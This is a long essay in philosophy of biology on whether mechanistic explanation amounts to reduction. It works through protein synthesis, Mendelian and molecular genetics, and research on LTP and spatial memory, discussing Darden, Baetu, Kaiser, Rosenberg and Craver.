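Biologists did correct a poor division into parts in the study of protein synthesis. Microsomes were defined as whatever a centrifuge brought down at a certain speed, and they turned out to be ribosomes mixed with scraps of membrane. Zamecnik's model, which included microsomes, was correct within its limits and led from free amino acids to protein. Biologists preferred the later model because they could also use it to predict how the protein would differ if a base in the messenger RNA were different. This suggests that a division into parts is better when it lets us answer more questions about how the result would change.

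This standard explains why biologists replaced microsomes with ribosomes and two other kinds of RNA, and it would also count against the four chunks. But it does not rule out the zooming error, because a description of every atom would answer even more of these questions. Franklin-Hall raises the same problem for mechanists who want explanations to go down only one level. If looking inside the cell improves an explanation, they need to say why looking further inside does not improve it more.

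A mechanism is always a mechanism for a particular phenomenon, so the details missing from an account of it depend on the question being asked. Zamecnik's 1953 scheme has most of what is needed to explain how amino acids become part of proteins, but it lacks the most important step for explaining how, in the same cell, they do so in a certain order. The choice of question does not settle everything, however, because a model of four chunks and a model of channels can both be used to answer the same question about a nerve cell.

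In *Mechanistic Mayhem*, Hochstein defends the mechanists against a related charge, that their explanations become trivial if nearly everything counts as a mechanism. He points out that nearly everything also changes over time, yet explanations by equations of change are not trivial, because only some equations describe a given system correctly. This answers objections that target only the broad definition of a mechanism, but not Franklin-Hall's, because the chunks and atoms in her objection are parts of true descriptions.

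### Mechanisms and descriptions of them

Hochstein thinks many disputes about mechanisms come from confusing three things: a mechanism in the world, a representation of it such as a model or diagram, and an explanation, meaning a scientifically appropriate answer to a question about why something happens. Some mechanists, including Craver, say the mechanism itself explains the phenomenon. Bechtel objects that "mechanisms do not explain themselves", because people do the explaining. Hochstein thinks this disagreement is mostly about wording, since Craver also distinguishes the mechanism from the text that describes it and from the act of communicating it.

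The 2000 definition also invites confusion between a mechanism and its description. Machamer and colleagues apply productive continuity both to mechanisms, which it makes regular, and to complete descriptions, which exhibit it. In 1953, Zamecnik's diagram of protein synthesis had a gap, but the process in rat liver did not. Gaps are therefore features of descriptions, and sketches and schemas are kinds of description.

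The distinction matters for how much detail a model should include. David Kaplan and Craver proposed that a model explains more when more of its variables correspond to parts and causes in the mechanism. Critics such as Mazviita Chirimuuta objected that some models in neuroscience explain well because they leave such details out. Kaplan and Craver replied in 2020 that they had meant only relevant details. This correction is sensible, but without a test of relevance it still faces the problem that Franklin-Hall raised.

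Hochstein suggests that scientists explain better when they know more about a mechanism, but that no single model has to contain everything they know. Different models simplify in different ways, and combining them can make each one worse. The table of the genetic code, for example, leaves out the ribosome, the enzymes and the transfer RNA, and a biologist who wants to predict the effect of a mutation is better off without those details. But the biologist needs to know about transfer RNA to understand why a mutation in one of its genes can make a cell translate a codon differently, as the suppressor mutations in the study of the lac repressor did.

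## Mendelian and molecular genetics: one mechanism after another, or a reduction?

Philosophers of biology have argued about reduction mostly over Mendelian and molecular genetics. Mendelian genetics, also called classical genetics, is the study of inheritance by means of crosses, as Morgan's group practised it. Molecular genetics is the study of DNA and of how cells copy and use it. Over some fifty years, philosophers have variously held that molecular genetics reduces the older field, replaces it, or extends it to questions it had left open. In 2005 Darden proposed instead that the two fields discovered "separate but serially connected mechanisms" (Darden 2006, *Relations Among Fields*).

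### From the parents' genes to the offspring's traits

The working entities of a mechanism are the parts that do the work. In segregation and independent assortment, these are whole chromosomes, which carry alleles into different gametes as they move apart. In replication (the copying of DNA) and gene expression (the use of a gene to make RNA and protein), they are stretches of DNA of various lengths and the molecules that act on them. According to Darden, these mechanisms also run at different times and together form a single series.

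Mendel had outlined this series with hardly any detail. Geneticists and cytologists then worked out some of its stages and left others as black boxes, steps they knew must occur but could not explain. They did not know how an allele is copied or how it affects a trait. Molecular biologists worked out how these steps occur. The table shows the series from the parents' genotype to a trait of their offspring.

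| Stage | Working entities | Who explained it |
|---|---|---|
| A parent's cell copies its genes | Strands of DNA, enzymes | Molecular biologists, after 1953; a black box for Mendelian geneticists |
| Paired chromosomes exchange pieces | Chromosomes | Geneticists and cytologists, by 1931 |
| The members of each pair go to different gametes, independently of other pairs | Chromosomes | Geneticists and cytologists, from 1902 |
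| Egg and sperm join, so the offspring has one member of each pair from each parent | Gametes and their chromosomes | Cytologists, by 1902 |
| The offspring's cells divide and copy the genes each time | Strands of DNA, enzymes | Molecular biologists; a black box for Mendelian geneticists |
| Cells use the genes to make RNA and protein, which affect the trait | Stretches of DNA, RNA, ribosomes, proteins | Biochemists and molecular biologists, as far as the protein; the way from protein to trait is often still a black box |

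DNA replication comes before segregation and is not a component of it, so even a complete account of how cells copy DNA would not imply that half the gametes of a hybrid Aa carry A. Darden cites the history of Mendelian and molecular genetics, and the way current textbooks present their results, as evidence that biologists see the two fields this way.

The description works less well for crossing-over, which has a molecular mechanism of its own. A protein called Spo11 cuts both strands of the DNA, and the broken DNA then joins its partner in a cross-shaped structure, the Holliday junction. The exchange of chromosome pieces consists of these events, so they do not come before or after it. The separation of chromosomes must have a molecular mechanism in the same sense. Darden's series thus fits the processes that Mendelian geneticists left unexplained, but not the molecular detail of the stages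 they did explain. The molecular events are parts of those stages, and a reductionist would want to begin with this relation of part to whole. Sahotra Sarkar, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, begins there. He argues that the molecular mechanisms of replication, recombination and cell division reductively explain the principles of Mendelian genetics, and that molecular biologists corrected the older field as well as completing it.

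### Correcting the genotype

If molecular biologists had only added stages to the series, their results should not change anything that Mendelian geneticists had already explained. Kitcher went further, holding that molecular detail would make the cytologists' account of meiosis less explanatory. Kenneth Waters replied that knowing how crossing-over works must improve our understanding of inheritance. Baetu, in *Mechanism schemas and the relationship between biological theories*, finds such claims too general to settle the matter and looks for particular cases. He calls it explanatory interference when molecular data lead to a more accurate genotype and so to a better Mendelian explanation.

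Mendelian geneticists had their own way to count genes. They crossed two strains that both showed a recessive mutant trait. If the mutations were in the same gene, neither parent had a working copy to pass on. So if the offspring were normal, the mutations had to be in different genes, with each parent supplying a working copy of the gene that was broken in the other. Geneticists call this result complementation, and Morgan found it in 1911 with white-eyed and pink-eyed flies.

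Baetu imagines a case in which this method gives the wrong number of genes. A chain of chemical reactions needs three enzymes, E1, E2 and E3, each with its own gene, and one working copy of each gene is enough. The gene for E1 never mutates in any population geneticists can study. E2 and E3 function only when they join to form a single protein, so mutations in their genes fail to complement each other. A geneticist who relies on crosses will conclude that there is one gene, with a working and a broken allele, whereas a biochemist who knows about the enzymes will look for at least three.

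Baetu does not work out why complementation would fail, but a simple example shows how it could. Suppose that E2 and E3 proteins join at random, whether or not they are broken, that a joined pair works only if both proteins do, and that the organism is normal if at least half of its pairs work. In an organism with one broken copy of the E2 gene, half of the pairs work, so the organism is normal and the mutation is recessive. When a strain without working E2 mates with a strain without working E3, the offspring have one broken copy of each gene. Only a quarter of their pairs work (a half times a half), so they are mutant even though they have a working copy of every gene.

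A geneticist could still find the second gene by mating two of these offspring. If the two genes are on different chromosomes, five sixteenths of the next generation should be normal, whereas two mutations in one gene would give almost no normal offspring. E1 is the more important half of the example because no amount of breeding would reveal its gene. Crosses reveal a gene only through differences between its alleles.

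One of Baetu's real cases is Huntington's disease, a fatal brain disorder. Geneticists had traced it to a dominant allele, but by his figures about 5 per cent of the people who inherited it never fell ill, and the rest were ill to different degrees. Geneticists said the allele had incomplete "penetrance" and variable "expressivity", terms that described this variation but didn't explain it. Molecular biologists then found that the gene contains a repeated sequence of three bases, CAG, which codes for the amino acid glutamine. The normal gene has fewer than 27 repeats and the disease gene has 36 or more, and nerve cells decay faster when there are more repeats. Geneticists had thus mistaken a series of alleles, with different numbers of repeats, for a single allele.

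Baetu points out that nobody fully understood the function of this gene or how the disease develops. The discovery improved the explanation by correcting the description of the genotype, without showing how the gene produces the trait. He also concludes that geneticists can do without the notion of penetrance here. That goes too far, because people with 36 to 39 repeats may or may not fall ill, and two people with the same number can fall ill at different ages.

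Baetu's other case concerns three inherited disorders of connective tissue that doctors have often taken for one disease. In Marfan syndrome, the mutation is in the gene for fibrillin-1, a protein found outside the cells. The favoured explanation is that fibrillin-1 normally binds the signalling protein TGFβ and keeps it inactive, and that when there is too little fibrillin-1, TGFβ causes inflammation that breaks down the tissue. The other two syndromes involve different genes, and Baetu infers that different treatments should help in each.

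| Syndrome | Mutated genes | Blocking the TGFβ receptor | Blocking the signal inside the cell | Gene therapy for collagen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marfan | Fibrillin-1 | May help | May help | No effect |
| Loeys-Dietz | TGFβ receptors | No effect | May help | No effect |
| Ehlers-Danlos | Genes that affect collagen | No effect | No effect | May help |

These entries are expectations, not trial results. They also concern treatment, which Mendelian geneticists never set out to explain, so by themselves they don't show that anyone had the pattern of inheritance wrong. But treating the two syndromes as one disease would also lead to a mistake about inheritance. Suppose a parent with Marfan syndrome and a parent with Loeys-Dietz syndrome have a child who inherits both mutations. If the syndromes were one disease with one gene, this child would have no normal copy and would pass the disease on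 to all of his or her own children. Since the genes are on different chromosomes, the true risk for each of those children is three in four.

### The schema and its instances

Baetu does not conclude that Darden was wrong. In the general schema of Mendelian genetics, alleles at particular places on chromosomes segregate and recombine. To explain a given pattern of inheritance, a geneticist must also specify which genes are involved, how many alleles they have and where they are. These details can come from crosses or from molecular data, and when the two conflict, geneticists usually prefer the explanation that includes the molecular data. The schema stays the same whether the explanation involves one gene or three. Opening the black boxes in the schema is a separate task, which Darden's account describes. Geneticists still use "segregation", "recombination" and "complementation" in their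 old senses, and Baetu sees no reason for them to restate these terms in molecular language.

This refutes the view, held by some opponents of reduction, that molecular data cannot improve a Mendelian explanation. It is weaker evidence against reductionism. The schema survives partly because it is so abstract that hardly any single case could contradict it. Molecular data can also fill in the schema only with the help of a connecting statement, that the stretches of DNA that cells copy into RNA behave in crosses like Mendelian genes. Baetu reports that the two kinds of unit overlap extensively. This connecting statement is close to what Nagel's connectability condition required. It falls short of a strict bridge law, since in the lac operon, for example, the cell copies three genes as a single stretch, and nobody has used it to derive Mendel's laws. But it connects the two vocabularies more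 closely than a picture of one mechanism after another suggests.

### Explaining by parts as a kind of reduction

Darden and Baetu both argue against a reduction of theories. A reductionist can agree with them and still hold that explaining a whole by its parts is a reduction, whether or not anyone derives a law. On this view, biologists carry out a reduction when they show how molecules produce the behaviour of a cell.

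Kaiser (2012), in *An Ontic Account of Explanatory Reduction in Biology*, examines what would make an explanation reductive in this sense. She observes that philosophers tend to choose a definition that suits their side. Reductionists often let a reductive explanation mention the parts, their relations and their organization, and some even include their surroundings, so that reductive explanations turn up almost everywhere in biology. Some opponents exclude the organization of the parts and the interactions between them, and then hardly any adequate explanation qualifies. Kaiser starts instead from the way biologists themselves discuss the merits and limits of reductionism. On her account a reductive explanation must meet two conditions:

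- It refers only to things at a lower level than the system whose behaviour it explains.
- It describes the parts "in isolation", which means that it includes only those properties and interactions that biologists can discover by studying the parts outside the system, for example in a test tube.

Most reductive explanations also cite only things inside the system, but Kaiser does not require this, because a reductive explanation can cite molecules in the system's surroundings.

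Isolation in this sense does not exclude relations between parts. Sarkar counts the explanation of haemoglobin's S-shaped oxygen-binding curve as reductive, although it depends on how the subunits are arranged and how they affect one another. Kaiser uses the example to show that a definition of reductive explanation that left out such relations would be a straw man. Her second condition fails when the organization of the whole changes the properties of the parts, so that they behave differently inside the system than outside it.

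In her view, all mechanistic explanations meet the first condition, but only some meet the second. Most mechanists also want to explain systems with feedback, whose parts depend on one another too much to study separately. She concludes that some mechanistic explanations are reductive and others are not.

Some mechanisms in Darden's series fit her conditions better than others. Gene expression meets them fairly well, at least in bacteria. Biochemists worked out much of protein synthesis in extracts of broken cells, and Gilbert and Müller-Hill used a centrifuge to observe the lac repressor binding to DNA and releasing it. Segregation seems to fit less well, because cytologists learned how chromosomes pair and separate by examining whole cells. If the question is why a particular gene entered a particular gamete, the explanation also fails the first condition, because it cites the chromosome,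 of which the gene is a part. The second condition is hard to apply, however, because it concerns what biologists can discover outside the system. A new laboratory technique might therefore show that an old explanation had been reductive.

### Rosenberg's charge against the mechanists

Alex Rosenberg thinks mechanists cannot easily separate their position from reductionism. *Making mechanism interesting* (Rosenberg 2015) argues, in effect, that their claims are either too cautious to matter or strong enough to be reductionist.

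For the first half, Rosenberg quotes the mechanists. One conclusion Machamer and colleagues reached in 2000 was that considering mechanisms is useful when studying the history of science, which is uncontroversial. In 2013 Craver and Darden wrote that the search for mechanisms drives "much of biology", and Rosenberg asks how much of the field that covers.

For the second half, Rosenberg takes a stricter rule that Craver and David Kaplan proposed in 2011 for parts of neuroscience. It requires the variables in a successful explanatory model to correspond to the components, activities and organization of a mechanism, and the dependencies between the variables to correspond to causal relations among the components. Rosenberg sees no good reason to limit the rule to neuroscience, so he extends it to all the life sciences and the social sciences. Biologists would then have to back every higher-level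 regularity with a lower-level mechanism, and he argues that many regularities would fail this requirement.

One of Rosenberg's examples is the rule that the skin of indigenous peoples is lighter the farther they live from the equator. The body needs ultraviolet light to make vitamin D, but the light also destroys a precursor of folate, which the body needs too. Natural selection has adjusted skin colour to balance the two effects. This mechanism also explains exceptions to the rule. The Inuit get enough vitamin D from fish and meat, and the ancestors of today's Cambodians moved north too recently for selection to have adjusted their skin colour. Rosenberg says that once we know this, distance from the equator is no longer part of the explanation, because it never caused anything, so the search for a mechanism has eliminated the regularity instead of supporting it.

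Rosenberg's example is less damaging than he believes. The old rule linked skin colour to distance from the equator, which varies along with the cause, ultraviolet light, but does not have it as a part. His replacement, that skin colour varies with the local amount of ultraviolet light, is still a generalization about whole populations. Scientists correct mistaken causes at every level. Genetics is a better test, since biologists did find the mechanism behind Mendel's ratios. The ratios survived, with a narrower scope, and the chromosomes explained why they hold. Whether a regularity survives the discovery of its mechanism seems to vary from case to case.

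Rosenberg's other argument is more general. Craver and Bechtel hold that causes and effects are always at the same level, and that apparent causation between levels is same-level causation combined with the fact that parts make up wholes. Rosenberg asks how there can then be causal regularities about Mendelian genes. If molecular causes, together with the way molecules make up genes, are enough to produce everything that genes do, the gene itself contributes nothing as a cause. If the gene does contribute something, it has a property that does not come from its parts, and no mechanist wants to accept such properties.

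### The mechanists' answer

Povich and Craver, in *Mechanistic Levels, Reduction, and Emergence*, defend the mechanists partly by appeal to organization. An aggregate property, such as the concentration of a fluid, is the sum of the properties of the parts and stays the same when the parts are rearranged, whereas what a mechanism does depends on their arrangement. For example, one toothpick laid across another can catapult a raisin, which neither can do alone. Like Machamer and colleagues, they add that biologists have to look at higher levels as well as lower ones to see what a part contributes. They value derivation as a test, because if the behaviour of the whole does not follow from what scientists know about the parts and their interactions, the scientists have missed something. But passing the test does not make a derivation an explanation, since one can also derive predictions from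 mere correlations.

The point about organization is correct, but few reductionists deny it. Kaiser quotes biologists on the reductionist side who reject the idea that a whole is just the sum of its parts. The appeal to context is a stronger objection, though mainly to theory reduction. As the Stanford Encyclopedia explains, the same molecular process can have different effects in different cells. Deducing the effect from molecular premises alone therefore requires premises that describe everything in the surroundings that influences it, whereas an explanation by parts can treat the surroundings as a fixed background. Bechtel goes further than most mechanists by including the surroundings and higher levels in the mechanistic explanation itself, a view that Kaiser finds unconvincing.

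Povich and Craver have a better reply to the argument about causes. When a nerve cell fires, it releases signal molecules. If it had not fired, it would probably not have released them. But it would still have released them in the same way if the charged particles in its membrane had been in slightly different places, as long as the voltage had changed by the same amount. If a cause is something that makes a difference to its effect, then the relevant cause is the firing rather than the exact arrangement of particles. The same reasoning applies to inheritance. Whether a fly has white or red eyes can depend on which X chromosome went into the egg, but most small displacements of the molecules within that chromosome would not have changed the eye color.

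Rosenberg could answer that mechanists describe such higher-level causes as physical mechanisms with the details left out. The cell's firing would then be the same cause as the particles' movement, described more abstractly. This seems right, and it means that the higher-level cause is not independent of the lower-level one. But it also undermines his suggestion that higher-level causes might be illusions, because a real cause is still real when described abstractly.

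### Which disagreements are about words

Whether describing a mechanism counts as a reduction depends on the definition. It does if reduction means explaining a whole by its organized parts, but not if reduction means deriving laws, and by Kaiser's conditions it sometimes does. No experiment could show which definition is right. The two sides also disagree little about what exists. The Royal Society of Biology's review of Rosenberg's 2020 book, *Reduction and Mechanism*, quotes his thesis that the "physical facts fix all the facts". Povich and Craver hold that the organized parts of a mechanism, in their context, make up its behaviour completely. They write that once the trigger, catch and bar of a mousetrap have all moved, nothing more has to happen for the trap to have fired.

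Other disagreements are factual. Baetu and Kitcher disagree about whether molecular data ever improve a Mendelian explanation, and the corrected genotypes show that they sometimes do. Experiments can test whether the parts of a system behave the same way outside it, and the answer will differ between systems.

Another factual question is how many different mechanisms can perform one function. Rosenberg argues that mechanists may treat a function as an abstract description of a mechanism only if the mechanisms that perform it resemble one another. He mentions an estimate that wings evolved independently forty times, and doubts that any informative generalization covers them all. He believes such cases are rare in biology, which would help the mechanists, but only evolutionary biologists could confirm that they are.

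Dominance raises the same problem inside genetics. Schaffner offered a molecular translation of "allele a is dominant over allele b", but the Stanford Encyclopedia objects that this translates only one instance, because many molecular situations can make an allele dominant. Even within the i gene of the lac system, the normal allele is dominant over i<sup>−</sup> for one molecular reason, and the super-repressed allele is dominant over the normal one for another.

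Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale, whose argument Povich and Craver report, suspect that such mismatches arise when philosophers describe the phenomenon coarsely and the mechanism finely. Geneticists could divide dominance into narrower kinds, each of which might match one type of molecular situation. But Mendel's 3:1 ratio requires only that one copy of an allele be enough to produce the trait, whatever the molecular reason. Geneticists who used only the narrower kinds would have to state the same ratio separately for each.

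## Spatial memory: joining fields across levels

Darden and Maull's interfield theories each join two fields, but research on memory involves many more. Psychologists test animals in mazes, anatomists trace the connections between brain cells, physiologists record electrical signals, and molecular biologists alter genes. Craver (2005), in *Beyond reduction*, argues that such fields integrate their research by adding constraints to the description of a single mechanism with several levels. A constraint is a finding that rules out some possible mechanisms or makes others more likely. For example, if anatomists find no connection between two groups of cells, an account in which signals pass directly from one to the other must be wrong. Miłkowski (2016), in *Integrating cognitive (neuro)science using mechanisms*, adds that findings constrain researchers' representations of a mechanism, which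 may contain deliberate simplifications.

Craver developed this view from research on spatial memory, an animal's ability to learn its way around a new place. He chose the case partly because other philosophers had presented it as a successful reduction.

### From the maze to the receptor

Craver (2002), in *Interlevel Experiments and Multilevel Mechanisms in the Neuroscience of Memory*, divides the mechanism into roughly four levels.

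| Level | What happens there | How researchers study it |
|---|---|---|
| Whole animal | A mouse learns where something is | Navigation and recognition tasks |
| Hippocampus | Cells form a map of the surroundings | Removing tissue, recording from many cells at once, brain imaging, computer models |
| Synapses | Connections between cells grow stronger | Electrodes and drugs |
| Molecules | Receptors open and let calcium into the cell | Biochemistry and genetic changes |

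The usual test for the top level is the Morris water maze, a pool of cloudy water with a platform hidden just below the surface. A mouse has to learn the platform's position from objects around the room. In 1957 William Scoville and Brenda Milner reported that a patient known as H.M. could no longer form memories of new facts and events after surgeons removed much of his hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, to treat his epilepsy. In rats, the hippocampus contains "place cells", each of which fires when the animal enters a particular spot. Together these spots cover the animal's surroundings.

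A synapse is a junction where one nerve cell passes signals to another. Long-term potentiation (LTP) is a lasting increase in the strength of a synapse after rapid, repeated stimulation. In the hippocampus it is thought to work as follows:

1. The sending cell releases glutamate, which binds to NMDA receptors on the receiving cell.
2. Each receptor changes shape and opens a channel, but magnesium blocks the channel while the receiving cell is at rest.
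3. If the receiving cell is active, its changed voltage releases the magnesium, and calcium flows in.
4. The calcium starts a chain of reactions that increases the number or sensitivity of another type of receptor, so that the same signal now has a larger effect. Later the cell also makes new proteins, which may change the shape of the synapse.

Calcium enters only when both cells are active at the same time. In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb suggested that memories form when this joint activity strengthens a synapse. Craver called the whole account a sketch, and his diagram of the reactions that calcium triggers ended in question marks.

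Size alone does not determine these levels. Dicing a hippocampus into cubes produces smaller pieces, but the cubes do nothing that helps explain how the hippocampus forms a map. Dividing a task into subtasks is not enough either if nobody can say which parts of the brain perform them. Neuroscientists sometimes dismiss diagrams of such subtasks as "boxology".

### How LTP became part of a memory mechanism

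*The Making of a Memory Mechanism* (Craver 2003) uses the original papers and interviews with the scientists to show that Larry Squire and Eric Kandel are wrong to describe the discovery of LTP as a planned search. In their account, Tim Bliss and Terje Lømo knew that the hippocampus was important for memory and set out to learn whether its synapses could store information.

In the 1950s, physiologists recording from the hippocampus knew they could revive a fading signal by raising the rate of stimulation for a few seconds. From 1956, some mentioned the effect in print as a curiosity that lasted a few minutes. They studied the hippocampus because of its role in epilepsy and because electrodes could easily reach its neat layers of cells. Few of them connected it with memory. In Per Andersen's laboratory in Oslo, Lømo accidentally found an effect that could last for hours, and he reported it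 in a short abstract in 1966. Bliss, who was interested in memory, joined him in 1968, and they published their full results in 1973.

Those results were erratic. Bliss and Lømo measured three signs of a stronger response in anaesthetized rabbits. All three appeared in only 29 per cent of the experiments, and half an hour after stimulation only 26 per cent still showed any of them. The effect became even less reliable when they continued the work in London.

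Ideas about the connection between synapses and learning also changed. In 1964 the physiologist John Eccles published a table that resembled a set of bridge laws, translating terms from Pavlov's psychology of conditioning into terms for nerve cell activity. But no known change in synapses was a suitable counterpart to learning. In the spinal cord, for example, researchers might stimulate a cell 500 times a second for half an hour to get an effect that lasted about an hour. Physiologists began to describe such changes more cautiously, as simple examples of learning or as analogous to it. In 1973 Bliss, Lømo and Tony Gardner-Medwin instead treated LTP as a possible component of a memory mechanism.

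This gave researchers two tasks. They had to look down, as Craver puts it, to find the mechanism that produces LTP, and look up to find what LTP contributes to the hippocampus and to memory. Both tasks required people from other fields. Gardner-Medwin knew how to record from awake rabbits, which allowed him and Bliss to show that LTP does not depend on anaesthesia. Biochemists later used drugs to find which receptors LTP requires. *Integrative modeling and the role of neural constraints* (2020) describes how findings at one level guided work at another. Once researchers knew that LTP occurs in the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus, they studied the synapses there and discovered the role of calcium.

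Craver concludes that the reduction model fits only one stage of this history, the one that Eccles's table represents. As with protein synthesis, the history cannot show that a derivation is impossible. The experiments provide a better argument against reduction. By 1975 physiologists could produce LTP in a thin slice of hippocampus kept alive in a dish. The slice does not learn where anything is, so a bridge law that identified learning with LTP would be false. A reductionist could add premises about how the synapses are connected, what the hippocampus does with their signals and what surrounds the animal, but together those premises would describe the multilevel mechanism.

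### The mutual manipulability test

In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), Craver proposed a test for whether a part belongs to the mechanism for a given behaviour. It has three conditions:

- The item is a part of the whole.
- Some intervention that changes the part's activity also changes the whole's behaviour.
- Some intervention that changes the whole's behaviour also changes the part's activity.

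Craver calls the last two conditions, taken together, mutual manipulability. A part that meets all three conditions is "constitutively relevant" to the behaviour, meaning it is a component of the mechanism. If neither kind of intervention has any effect, the part is irrelevant. If only one kind has an effect, the test does not settle whether the part is relevant.

Experiments with AP5, a drug that prevents LTP by blocking NMDA receptors, address the second condition. *The 1980s*, a history of research on these receptors, describes how Richard Morris and his colleagues injected the drug into the fluid-filled spaces of rats' brains. Over five days in the water maze, the treated rats took much longer than untreated ones to learn where the platform was, and spent much less time in the correct quarter of the pool. They performed normally on a visual discrimination test, so it is unlikely that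 the drug had just impaired their sight. By changing the time of the injection, the researchers found that rats need the receptors to form a memory but not to keep or retrieve it.

In *Molecular mechanisms for the destabilization and restabilization of reactivated spatial memory*, researchers put AP5 into the hippocampus of mice 30 minutes before each day's training, and it impaired them on the first and second days. Anisomycin, which stops cells from making proteins, had no effect on the first day but a large one on the second. In a test on the third day, 11 mice that had received no active drug searched mainly in the correct quarter, while 10 that had received anisomycin showed no preference. These results fit the sketch of LTP, in which calcium acts quickly and new proteins matter later.

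For the third condition, researchers change what the animal does and observe how the part responds. In 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky discovered place cells by recording from cells in the hippocampus of rats in a maze. In 1993 Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton recorded from 70 to 150 cells at once and could predict a rat's path from the recordings.

Neither type of experiment is enough alone. Place cells might fire because of another process that also guides the rat, without contributing to navigation. Blocking a receptor, or changing activations inside a neural network, shows that the part makes a difference, but the intervention may also do unintended damage. Craver therefore values a third type of experiment, in which researchers strengthen a component. In 1999 Ya-Ping Tang and colleagues altered adult mice to have more of a form of NMDA receptor common in young mice. Their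 LTP resembled that of young mice. They also learned faster and remembered longer than normal adults, which accidental damage is unlikely to cause.

The recordings show that navigation changes the activity of place cells, but they don't show that it produces LTP. *A Specific Role of Hippocampal NMDA Receptors and Arc Protein* notes that researchers usually produce LTP by electrical stimulation, although they have found some of its markers in freely learning animals. So the evidence that LTP meets the third condition is weaker than the evidence that it meets the second.

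### Doubts about what the receptors do

The most impressive evidence in Craver's 2002 paper came from mice in which researchers had deleted a gene for the NMDA receptor. In 1996 Joe Tsien and colleagues reported a way to delete it in only one region of the hippocampus. The deletion had effects at every level. The mice had no LTP in that region, their place cells responded to larger, less sharply defined areas, and they swam around the water maze at random.

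Later studies found that the deletion had spread beyond the hippocampus. Taylor, Bus and colleagues (2014), in *Hippocampal NMDA receptors are important for behavioural inhibition*, used mice that lacked the receptors in two regions of the hippocampus and had lost very few elsewhere. The researchers could not produce LTP in the main pathway they tested, yet these mice learned the position of a hidden platform as well as normal mice did. The mice lacking the receptors had trouble only when the platform was moved to the opposite quarter of the pool.

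Taylor and colleagues suspected that the mice could remember places but could not resist a tempting wrong choice. They trained 11 of these mice and 10 normal ones in a pool with two identical black balls on the surface. One ball marked the platform, and a mouse could identify it only by its position in the room. For ten days, with eight trials a day, every mouse started equally far from both balls, and the two groups learned equally well. The researchers then included 16 trials that started near the wrong ball. On these trials, the altered mice chose the wrong ball more often than the normal mice did. But when the researchers removed the balls and the platform, both groups searched the correct quarter of the pool equally.

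The difference on the 16 trials only just reached statistical significance. The altered mice had also unexpectedly lost cells in the dentate gyrus, which might have contributed to their errors. But neither problem explains how they learned the platform's position so well without LTP in that pathway. The AP5 experiments are harder to reconcile with this result. AP5 injected into the brain's fluid can reach other regions, but that does not easily explain the results from mice that received it directly in the hippocampus.

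The receptors still affect what mice do in the maze, so they meet the second condition for some behaviour, but which behaviour is disputed. A mouse may fail to reach the platform because it does not know where the platform is, or because it cannot resist a nearer ball. Mutual manipulability connects a part with a behaviour as the researchers have described it, and they have to find the right description by other means. Here behavioural experiments corrected a claim about molecules, which is the kind of constraint from above that Craver's account leads us to expect.

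### Local levels and top-down influence

In *Top-down causation without top-down causes*, Craver and Bechtel (2007) say that one thing is at a lower level than another if and only if it is a component in the mechanism for something the other does. An NMDA receptor is therefore at a lower level than the hippocampus, which it helps to function. But the receptor and a liver cell cannot be ranked by level, because neither is a component of the other.

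Levels in this sense are local to a mechanism, unlike Oppenheim and Putnam's layers, which divide the whole of nature. *Structures of Scientific Theories* connects the layered picture with the derivational view of reduction, which encourages people to match each layer of nature with one layer of theory and one field of science. On Craver's view, researchers must discover how many levels a given mechanism has, and one group may work on several of them. Tsien and his colleagues, for example, altered a gene and measured the effects all the way up to swimming.

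Local levels raise the question of whether a whole can cause changes in its own parts. When a mouse starts to explore a maze, receptors in its hippocampus open, but Craver and Bechtel argue that the behaviour of the whole mouse does not cause this. In their view, a cause must be distinct from its effect, whereas a whole contains its parts. Causes also usually come before their effects and do not depend on them in return, but a whole and its parts change together. They borrow an example from Patricia Churchland, in which a cookbook correctly explains that microwave ovens speed up the molecules in food, but adds that the molecules then produce heat by rubbing together. The addition is wrong because the faster motion is itself the heat.

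Their alternative, which they call a mechanistically mediated effect, combines same-level causation with the relation of parts to a whole. For example, when Hal starts to play tennis, his muscle cells use more glucose. Nerve signals make his muscles contract, the contractions turn ATP into ADP, and the extra ADP speeds up the reactions that break down glucose. The nerve signals and contractions are part of Hal's playing, so the game does not act on his cells as a separate cause. Similarly, sights and sounds in a maze affect the mouse's sense organs, and signals travel from there to the hippocampus, where cells release glutamate and the receptors open.

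Craver and Bechtel assume from the start that mechanisms explain all higher-level causes, and they do not refute the view that wholes have powers no mechanism could explain. They argue only that such powers would not belong to a higher level of mechanism and are made no more plausible by biology's success with mechanisms.

### Changing a whole without changing its parts

This account creates a difficulty for Craver's own test. If wholes do not act on their parts, it is unclear how an experimenter can change a part by intervening on the whole. Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter developed this objection in 2016. Craver took his notion of an intervention from James Woodward's theory of causation, in which an ideal intervention to test whether one thing influences another must affect the second only through the first. But navigation consists partly of activity in the hippocampus, so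 anyone who changes how a rat navigates also changes some of the parts directly. Baumgartner and Gebharter call such interventions "fat-handed" because they change several things at once. If they are right, nothing can meet Craver's third condition as he first stated it.

Craver, Stuart Glennan and Mark Povich replied in 2021 by revising the test. In their version, experimenters change the conditions that start navigation rather than navigation itself. For instance, they put a rat in a maze and observe the cells. In a matching experiment, they change the cells and observe where the rat goes. A part belongs to the mechanism if it lies causally between the starting conditions and the result. Both experiments use ordinary interventions, and neither requires a whole to act on its own parts.

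This answers the objection but gives up the literal claim that researchers manipulate the part by manipulating the whole. It also depends more on where researchers place the beginning and end of the mechanism. A swimming mouse's muscles act between its entry into the pool and its arrival at the platform, but few people would call them part of spatial memory. The heart is similar, since swimming makes it beat faster and stopping it ends all swimming. Craver and Bechtel accept that damage to a part is only initial evidence, because the part may just be a background condition. Controls such as the visual test in the AP5 experiment help, since a failing heart would have ruined performance on that test too.

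### From molecules directly to behaviour

John Bickle thinks neuroscientists have already achieved reductions. In 1998 he described research on LTP as an accomplished reduction of memory consolidation, the process that makes memories last. Since 2003 he has defended a "ruthless" reductionism that does not require deriving laws. Neuroscientists intervene on a molecule and track the animal's behaviour. If the behaviour changes as expected, he argues, the molecular events, together with the circuits that connect them to the muscles, "directly explain the behavioral data".

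One of his examples is a 2000 study of social recognition by Jeffrey Kogan and colleagues. *The multiplicity of experimental protocols* (Sullivan 2009) describes it in detail. An adult mouse met a young one for two minutes and met it again 24 hours later. Normal mice spent less time investigating the young mouse at the second meeting. Seven mice with reduced levels of CREB, a protein that helps to switch on genes, investigated it as much as they had the first time, apparently because they had forgotten it.

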